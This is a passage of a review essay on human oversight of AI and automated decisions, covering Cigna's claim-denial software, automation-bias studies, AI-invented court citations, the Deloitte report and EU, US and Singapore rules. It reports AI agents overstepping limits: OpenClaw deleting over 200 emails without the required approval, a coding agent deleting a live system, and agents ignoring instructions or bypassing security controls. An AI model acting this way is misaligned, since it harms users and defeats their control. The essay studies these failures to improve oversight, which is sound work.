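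The health plans in that lawsuit promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even provide oversight, though the 1.2-second figure was still an allegation. On the evidence he had, PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

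Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may eventually show how long doctors spent on each claim.

Errors are hard to count. *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) reports that a congressional committee chair wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so, as with MiDAS, successful appeals are weak evidence of how often the system was wrong overall. In one case, Cigna denied coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier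 deficiency, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor did look at the file and still reached a decision that seems absurd, so more human review would not necessarily have helped.

Cigna gave the software too much authority, mainly because it had promised patients medical judgement. The individual sums were small and the decisions reversible, so automatic denials might have been justified if Cigna had explained them honestly and made it easy to correct a code. Instead, Cigna kept a doctor's signature on the denial letters, implying that somebody had used medical judgement when doctors had barely looked at the decisions.

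### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

PxDx doctors had no time to check, but experiments can show what happens when people have more time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, which is what most reviewers do. Results were better for tasks where people created something, though far fewer experiments had tested those.

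A later trial measured automation bias more directly. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with correct advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by more than 20 percentage points. All the physicians had completed AI training, so training alone is not a reliable protection.

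The prediction that people check a better system less also has some experimental support. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI assessed the CVs less accurately than those with the lower-quality one, because they put in less effort. An organisation that upgrades its model and keeps the same reviewers may therefore gain less accuracy than it expects, or even lose some.

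Approving an AI agent's plan is also difficult because the reviewer has to imagine what each step will do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised language-model agents in six everyday tasks, some of them risky, such as booking flights and paying by card. The agents did well when the plan was good and users took part in carrying it out, but people easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

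Data from real use suggest that people also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which could be a better use of their attention. But the data do not show how many harmful steps they missed, and they come from the company that sells the agent.

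Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and note that it is usually unintentional. People may accept an output they don't particularly trust because they lack the time to check it. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they control it.

### Reviewers who reject right ones

People can also do harm by disagreeing. If a system is wrong with probability q, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but overturns a share s of its correct decisions, her review improves accuracy only when

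cq > s(1 − q)

A system that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors but overturns 5% of the correct decisions removes 30 errors and adds about 48, raising the total to about 68. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than about 3% of the correct decisions. If the system were right only 80% of the time and she still caught 60% of the errors, she could overturn nearly 15% of the correct decisions and still reduce the total.

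Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that human reviewers can make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

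The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had similar results. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, so unrestricted human overrides may do more harm.

This is a strong argument against assuming that more human control makes decisions safer. It is a weaker argument for removing the reviewer, because accuracy gives every error the same weight. If each of the 30 errors she removes would have made somebody lose their home, and each of the 48 she adds causes a day's delay, the review is well worth having. A person may also be owed a hearing even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average.

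### Delegating the dishonest part

Reviewers can fail to check a system because they would rather not know what it does. Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

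About 95% of participants reported die rolls honestly when they did it themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to software by setting a general goal between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% stayed honest. Participants cheated much less when they gave the software explicit rules, probably because they had to spell out the lie. In further experiments, language models carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

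Rolling a die for small sums is very different from running an insurance company, and these participants were giving instructions, not reviewing results. The finding still bears on who can act as a check. A manager who tells a system to "reduce costs" has not asked for wrongful refusals, and she may be more comfortable not knowing how the system achieved the savings. An organisation should therefore not rely on a person who sets a goal and benefits from meeting it to review the outcome.

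### Blame without control

A nominal reviewer is also useful to an organisation because she can take the blame for failures. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may be held responsible for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

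One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation. They made serious mistakes, but explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out the design that gave them control at the worst moment.

The concept needs careful use because it could excuse anyone who works with a machine. Cigna's medical directors, for example, signed the denials and could presumably have objected. Aghion and Tirole mention a legal argument that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real authority. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with 32 cases a day should answer for an error she missed, but if she has 400, most of the responsibility belongs to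 whoever set that number.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policies that call for such oversight with research on people's ability to provide it. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review.

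His proposal would rightly require agencies to prove that their human oversight works. It could also be slow, and an agency that cannot provide that proof might respond by removing the human reviewer and keeping the algorithm. The legal oversight duties that some governments have since adopted face the same difficulty if an organisation can meet them just by having someone sign off.

### When review helps

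Review works best when checking a decision is much easier than making it. Tomašev and colleagues call this verifiability. A mathematical proof can take weeks to find and minutes for a computer to check, whereas a reviewer of an open-ended research report may have to repeat much of the research. In the earlier calculation, cutting a proper check from 15 minutes to three would raise E from 8% to 40% without hiring anyone.

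Reviewers also help when they have information that the system lacks. The better judges seem to have had such information. The officers who compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt could get it by contacting the recipient or the employer. A reviewer who sees only the fields the software uses has less to contribute, especially if the software already analyses them better. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent to them lacked even basic patient information.

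The reviewer must also be able to reject the system's proposals. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience can stop junior crew from speaking up. A new employee reviewing a system that senior managers have praised may be in a similar position. Measuring how often reviewers disagree with the system helps, but a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that reviewers aren't checking its proposals. Inserting some proposals known to be wrong and counting how many are approved would distinguish the two.

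### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these experiments probably make reviewers look more alert than they are at work. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases that one group of physicians saw, but a reviewer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases may go days without encountering an error. Participants usually work for an hour or so and have no backlog. They also know they are in a study, and many will suspect a trick.

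Reviewers in a real office do have some advantages over participants in an experiment. Experienced staff can learn where a particular system tends to fail, ask a colleague, or set a case aside until the next day. Few experiments last long enough to measure this. The studies in the 2024 meta-analysis also predate current models, so its averages are poor estimates of how well people work with AI now. Its finding about which partner is better probably still holds.

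Field evidence has the opposite weakness. The judges' record comes from real decisions with serious consequences, but nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if a judge had decided differently, so the researchers had to infer it. Cigna's records show how fast doctors worked but not how many of their denials were wrong. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. It could have learned much more by also measuring the share of those denials that a second doctor, with the file and enough time, would have approved.

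## How failures of individual use differ

Cigna's medical directors used software that their employer had built and set up. But many people who get into trouble with AI chose the tool themselves, and no organisation had given it any authority. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse. Nobody holds an inquiry into one person's misuse, so most of the evidence comes from forum posts, surveys and court decisions.

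### What users report about their agents

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written by nearly 83,000 people between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to identify 4,367 posts (2.7%) that described a delegation failure, in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. This includes changing files outside the task, but not merely being unable to solve a coding problem.

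Users complained most about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4% of the 6,623 failures in these posts) and agents that ignored explicit instructions (13.0%). Agents acted outside the scope of the task in 7.5% of the failures and took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%.

Like the percentages from the incident collections, the 2.7% is not a failure rate. People whose agents work without problems have little reason to post about them, and people cannot post about failures they never noticed. Most of the posts came from forums about coding or running one's own models, so they may not represent other kinds of work.

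The mix of complaints on Reddit is also a poor guide to which failures users experience most. The researchers asked 73 experienced users about the same 23 types of failure, showing each person written examples of five. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Unprompted recall was also unreliable. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

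Participants expected the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. These ratings are opinions about short scenarios, given by 14 to 17 people per type, and people may rate a failure as severe partly because it is hidden. The pattern still makes the survey's own figures harder to interpret. Only 5 of 17 participants reported experiencing an agent bypassing a security control, but this could be because it is uncommon or because some of the other 12 missed it.

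Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope. But the researchers recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part.

Mittal and colleagues study users because users define the task, grant the agent its authority and bear the consequences. This fairly describes a programmer using a coding agent, but the people who received Robodebt letters bore the consequences without defining the task or granting the system its authority.

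### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced the largest public record of individual misuse. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, though in some of these decisions nobody confirmed that AI was the source.

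eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database had 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 that December. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. It grew by about three decisions a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in both periods since, so on these dates its growth is fast but no longer speeding up.

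Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis that puts their share at 60% of the US cases.

These numbers measure how often courts catch people, and courts are unusually good at it because the other side has a reason to look up every citation and the judge may do so too. A letter or a school essay has no opposing party to look for wrong answers. The database also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the filings in which people used AI and checked the results properly.

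### The assistant that deleted 200 emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that an AI agent called OpenClaw had been deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026), but deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

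Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes an attempt to delete emails, while the researcher Kate Crawford, quoted by Fortune (2026), spoke of Yue's "entire inbox". The figure of 200 emails is probably the most reliable, because TechBriefly attributes it to Yue's own posts.

Yue attributed the failure to her main inbox being too large, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a long session fills the space a model has for text, the software compresses the earlier part, and her instruction to wait was lost in that compression.

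Yue thought that OpenClaw would act only after approval, but it could delete email without it. As with the code freeze at SaaStr, the limit was only an instruction and did not restrict the agent's access. Her test was also too easy, since good results on a small inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. Organisations make both mistakes, but Yue's case differs because she lost her own emails and knew about it almost at once. The AI Incident Database lists her as both the person who deployed the agent and the person harmed.

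### One wrong letter, or 10,000

Suppose people who are refused a benefit have 28 days to appeal. A caseworker asks a chatbot for the deadline, is told "14 days" and copies it into one letter. Elsewhere, an agency sends 10,000 people automated letters with the same wrong deadline.

| | The caseworker's letter | The agency's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the authority | The caseworker, by trusting the answer | Management, or whoever left the setting on |
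| How many decisions one error reaches | One, unless she reuses the text | 10,000, and more until somebody stops it |
| Who bears the harm | One claimant, and perhaps the caseworker | Thousands of claimants, none of whom chose the system |
| Who can notice | The caseworker, a colleague or the claimant | Whoever compares complaints; each claimant sees one letter |
| Whether those affected can refuse or appeal | Yes, and the agency has no stake in the error | On paper, but the letter itself puts them off |
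| Which remedy fits | Training, and checking the rule | Changing what the system may send without approval |

If 2% of claimants would have appealed in the last two weeks, the agency's error makes about 200 people miss their chance to appeal. The caseworker's error affects one claimant, who has a one in fifty chance of missing hers. Training caseworkers would not prevent the agency's error, because no caseworker reads the automated letters.

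One advantage of scale is that repeated errors are easier to notice. If one recipient in 500 knows the real deadline and complains, the caseworker's mistake will almost certainly go unnoticed, but the agency will receive about 20 complaints. It can then find the cause quickly, provided that somebody reads the complaints together instead of handling each one separately.

Individual use can also spread an error widely, so reach is a less reliable distinction than it seems. If 200 caseworkers in different offices ask the same popular chatbot the same question, many may copy the same wrong answer into their letters without any decision by their organisations. No office would see the pattern, and nobody could correct all the letters at once. This is arguably worse than an error in a shared template, which someone is responsible for correcting.

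The user also does not always bear the harm. A self-represented litigant who cites an invented case mostly harms herself, though her opponent has to pay someone to look for it. A lawyer who cites one harms a client, who may not have known that the lawyer used AI.

The remedy depends at least as much on what the tool can do as on who uses it. Training suits a chatbot that only gives answers. Yue, who works on AI safety, presumably needed no training in the risks, and an agent that could read her email but not delete it would have protected her better. Individuals can also change an agent's permissions, but they often don't. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users' most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36%). Participants who had experienced a failure were less likely to suggest changing its permissions than those who had only imagined one. Changing the instructions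 looks like the weaker remedy, because agents in the ROGUE-AI replications often caused harm after the user had restated the rule.

### Founders and other one-person managements

A founder who works alone with a coding agent, as at SaaStr and PocketOS, is both the user and the management. Asking who granted the agent its authority therefore does not show whether a failure was individual or organisational.

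A better test is to ask who else depends on the system. A founder whose agent deletes her own notes has had an individual accident. But if the agent deletes the bookings of rental firms that have never heard of it, those firms, like an agency's claimants, did not choose the system and cannot switch it off. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a similar deletion, in which Anthropic's Claude Code removed the live system of DataTalks.Club. Even a one-person business can over-delegate, and it owes its customers a working backup, though it would be unreasonable to expect it to have an AI review board as well.

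### Tools that nobody approved

Staff use of a chatbot that the employer has not approved seems to count as individual use only while management doesn't know about it, because the organisation has granted the chatbot no authority. If a head of department finds out that her staff draft refusals in private chatbot accounts and is pleased with the turnaround times, she has accepted the arrangement, even if the written policy forbids it.

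Unapproved use does make errors harder to trace. If the caseworker used a private account, the agency has no log to search for other letters with the same wrong deadline.

But approval alone is a weak safeguard. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A firm that bans ChatGPT, buys one of these systems and stops checking its output could easily do worse than a firm whose lawyers secretly use ChatGPT and check everything.

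Who signs the result can matter more. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used a generative AI tool, and the court then issued an order against the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a nonexistent appellate decision and declarations by fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The district court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, vacated a preliminary injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. One employee's use of a tool had affected a statewide law because a judge issued the draft as a court order. The state's lawyers appealed successfully, but few people who receive a wrong benefits letter have comparable legal help.

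### Deloitte's false references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had never written. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors, and the department learned of them from a journalist on 22 August.

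In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, at the end of the project. They used the tools to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's case, which had ended Robodebt's averaging, and to "complete and format citations". Asking a language model to complete a citation probably makes a fabricated one more likely. Deloitte said that everyone on the team had received training in responsible use, and that staff had reviewed the output but missed some errors.

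The client had approved a different use of AI, which was analysing computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the client complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had written to the finance department that it had explained their cause. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The client asked for the last instalment back, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the fee, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid.

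Deloitte's explanation changed in October, when its chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). This seems to conflict with the September letter, according to which staff had reviewed the output as the policies required. The later version is more believable because it is more damaging to Deloitte. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December.

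Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. It put the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) through a further review under its chief risk officer, but the department still had to publish another corrected version in February 2026.

On this evidence, the case is individual misuse that Deloitte's quality control should have caught. The tools could not send or decide anything, and staff chose to use them for references. The case would look more like over-delegation if managers knew teams handled citations this way and had budgeted no hours to check them.

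Fortune (2025) also reported allegations of fabricated, AI-generated research in a Deloitte report for a Canadian government. With two such reports, a single careless employee is a less convincing explanation. But Deloitte's national firms are legally separate and have about 312,000 staff worldwide (Deloitte, 2025), so two reports are weak evidence of a common practice.

### Do employers cause individual misuse?

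One objection to the distinction is that employers create much of what looks like individual misuse. They set targets for using AI, allow no time to check its output, and blame whoever signed the work.

The objection cannot apply to the people representing themselves, whose cases make up most of Charlotin's database. They have no employer, and many turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer. But it may well apply to the lawyers. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

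The failure in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the brief with six invented decisions, was partly the firm's and partly the lawyers'. According to Charlotin's summary, the lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their firm's limited research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. The firm chose that subscription. But when the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. A better subscription would not have prevented that conduct. The judge imposed a US$5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and the firm jointly. A court in Cook County, Illinois, put more of the blame on the employer, ordering an attorney to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

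A workload can make misuse almost certain, as with the refund clerks who had 29 seconds per request. If caseworkers can meet their daily target for letters only by leaving some unchecked, more training will not help, because they already know they should check.

The objection is therefore right about some employees, but an organisational cause alone does not make a failure over-delegation. An office with an impossible target is badly managed whether its staff use a chatbot or an old template. It over-delegates once its managers know that staff are sending the chatbot's letters unchecked and keep the target anyway, because the office has then accepted that the chatbot decides what those letters contain.

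### Evidence that would place a case

The most important documents for classifying a case are routine ones, such as workload figures, permission settings and messages to managers. A case is a failure of individual use if staff had a clear rule and enough time to follow it, and the person at fault ignored the rule or hid what they were doing. It becomes an organisational failure if the tool could act for everyone by default, if managers rewarded its use without asking about checks, or if somebody had reported the problem and nothing changed.

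Colleagues are the best comparison available. If only one caseworker in 50 sends out unchecked answers under the same target, her manager should talk to her, but if 30 do, the manager should look at the target.

In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case from December 2025, the court found five other cases in which "the same firm or attorney" had admitted misusing AI, even though the attorneys had attended training, according to Charlotin. The six cases would suggest an individual failure if they all came from one attorney, but a problem with how the firm works if they were spread across it. The court disqualified the lawyers from the case and ordered an audit of all past filings, which should show whether one attorney or several were responsible.

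## What should be in place before authority is granted

The court in *Billups* ordered its audit after lawyers had misused AI in their filings. An organisation can record most of the facts needed for such an audit before it lets a system act: what the system may do alone, how it performed in tests, who watches it and who can stop it. Some governments now ask for this information in advance.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, already binds federal agencies. Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, and the country's digital ministry (MDDI) describes it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

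| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memorandum M-25-21 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding on federal agencies; intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices | Voluntary |
| Before use | The provider tests against limits set in advance | The agency tests and writes an impact assessment | The organisation limits the agent's tools, tests it and rolls it out gradually |
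| Who can intervene | Trained people with authority to override and stop the system | Trained operators, with a fail-safe and an appeal | A person who approves high-stakes or irreversible steps |
| When authority ends | When the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk | When the system does not meet the minimum practices | When the organisation decides, on the basis of monitoring |

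According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date was previously 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The new dates also apply to organisations that use these systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Even then, these duties would not cover some of the systems in this review. Robodebt's calculation was simple division, which probably does not count as AI, and a coding agent such as Kiro is not normally high-risk.

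### Proof before use

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 9* (European Commission) requires the provider to test a high-risk system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before anyone puts it into service. The provider chooses the thresholds, but fixing them in advance still helps, because a provider that finds 30 errors can't then set the limit at 30.

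A provider's test may reveal little about how a system will perform on a deployer's own cases. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they control the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and representative. It does not require them to test the system locally before using it, so a benefits agency could apparently comply while relying on the provider's results.

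The American memorandum is stricter on this point. The agency itself must plan tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If a vendor won't show its code or model, the agency can query the service and study the answers, or send the vendor test data and ask for the results. Querying the service gives better evidence because the vendor doesn't run the test. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process and covers the effects of both using and not using AI.

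These duties apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects somebody's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the duties just by adding a human approver. It could still argue that the output was only one consideration among several. That argument might have exempted the Dutch risk model, which only chose files for officials to review.

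OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. This is reasonable because agencies need a way to gather evidence. The same officer can waive requirements when meeting them would increase overall risk or block critical operations, a power that sits awkwardly with the officer's duty to promote AI adoption. The main protection is that the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. The officer must also recertify each waiver every year.

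The OMB memorandum gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place. In the month it came out, the government ended the humanities grants that two officials had sorted with ChatGPT.

### A person who can intervene

*Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to ensure that an overseer can understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

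For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid let employees with almost no training, acting alone, confront shoppers based on an alert.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases an overseer may have to handle. A court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An organisation that gives its reviewer 72 seconds per case could therefore claim to comply. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but a trial by Qazi and colleagues of physicians trained to use AI suggests that this is a weak remedy.

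Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, offers more practical guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It reserves human approval for significant steps, such as irreversible ones, and recommends regular audits of that oversight. The May 2026 version adds monitoring of reviewers' override rates and response times, which would have flagged a doctor who denied claims in 1.2 seconds. The revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, several of which sell AI products, and their input may have made it gentler on vendors.

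A stop button also comes too late for fast, irreversible actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS. The organisation has to prevent these by withholding permission in advance.

People affected by a decision also need to know that an AI system was involved and be able to challenge the outcome. Article 26 requires that they be told when a high-risk system is involved. The American memorandum goes further by providing for timely human review and a chance to appeal harmful high-impact decisions, according to the law firm summary *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* by Winston & Strawn.

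### When authority has to end

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and tell the provider and the authorities once it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. The threshold for suspension is rightly low. By that standard, the lawyers' advice of 2014 would have been enough to suspend Robodebt long before a court ruled on it.

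The deployer has to judge its own system, however, so the duty works only if warnings reach someone with the power to act. At OpenAI, responders knew about the agents' message board in June, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 report by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, usually the chief information officer. That person often could not halt a deployment.

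The American memorandum instead says that an agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. This rule is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, but an agency could complete all the paperwork for a harmful system and keep it running.

Many systems fall outside both sets of rules. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary duties of care already apply to these systems. In publicly known cases, agents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so harm of that kind is foreseeable even if nobody can predict the exact mistake. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Although they have their own registry and enforcement system to promote, and their argument interprets case law that mostly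 predates AI agents, it is a sound account of what a careful director should do.

### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose an agency wants software to make 50,000 decisions a month without approval. It pilots the software on 300 cases, and experts check every one and find no serious errors.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of an error-free pilot is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still compatible with the pilot, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

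(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the shortcut 3/n works for any large error-free sample of n cases. At a rate of 1%, which the pilot neither establishes nor rules out, the software would make 500 serious errors a month. Software that makes 250 a month would get through a 300-case pilot without a serious error more than one time in five.

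If the agency can tolerate 20 serious errors a month, which is 0.04% of decisions, it needs a much larger sample:

n = 3/0.0004 = 7,500 error-free cases

The software can produce 7,500 decisions in less than five days. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 1,875 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. If the sample contains one serious error, the number of cases required rises to about 11,900.

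A test this strict also fails good software. A system that would make ten serious errors a month, half of what the agency tolerates, has a 78% chance of failing by making at least one in 7,500 cases.

Statistics can't determine how many errors are acceptable. Someone has to decide whether 20 late refunds, or 20 wrongful evictions, are acceptable, and OMB's approach is to have a trained and accountable official accept the risk.

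### What a clean pilot can hide

The calculation assumes that the pilot cases are a random sample of the cases the software will handle, and that one error does not make another more likely. The second assumption is often false for software, because it applies a faulty rule to everybody the rule fits. Suppose 1% of claimants are foster carers, whom the software handles badly. A sample of 7,500 contains about 75 of them, and even if the pilot finds no errors in those 75 cases, the error rate for carers could still be as high as 3/75, or 4%. If 500 carers apply each month, the software could make 20 serious errors a month in their cases while the agency stayed within its overall tolerance.

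It also assumes that the experts recognise every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the agency needs 12,500 apparently clean cases to support the same claim.

Good results on easy cases can also mislead, as they did with Summer Yue's small test inbox. Tomašev and colleagues foresee an agent building a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Testing on a random sample doesn't protect against attackers, because they look for the rare case that fails.

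Once the vendor updates the model, the 7,500 cases are, strictly speaking, evidence about the old version. The agency can run the stored cases through the new version, which takes little work because it already knows the right answers. But stored cases become less representative of current ones over time, and the vendor may have trained the new model on them, so that it passes without being any better. OMB lists both ongoing testing in real-world conditions and a check that vendors have not used the test data for training.

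A sensible agency would add some new cases after every update and lower the system's authority until staff have checked them. Its contract with the vendor should require notice of each update so that the agency knows when to do this.

### Authority in steps

An agency with a clean 300-case pilot doesn't have to choose between full authority and none. If it tolerates 20 serious errors a month and has checked n representative cases without finding one, the number of decisions that the software may make alone each month is

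V = 20n/3

| Error-free cases checked so far | Decisions the software may make alone each month |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 |
| 2,300 | about 15,300 |
| 7,500 | 50,000 |

In the first month, the software makes 2,000 randomly chosen decisions alone and staff approve the rest. Experts check all 2,000 afterwards. If they find no serious error, the agency has 2,300 clean cases and can raise the limit. In the second month, the experts check another 5,200. The agency grants the software full authority in the third month, without ever accepting more risk than it chose at the start.

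An agent can also have different levels of authority for different actions. In the arrangements IMDA describes, a person may have to approve only critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. The agent acts alone on everything else, so the list of critical steps largely determines how much authority it has.

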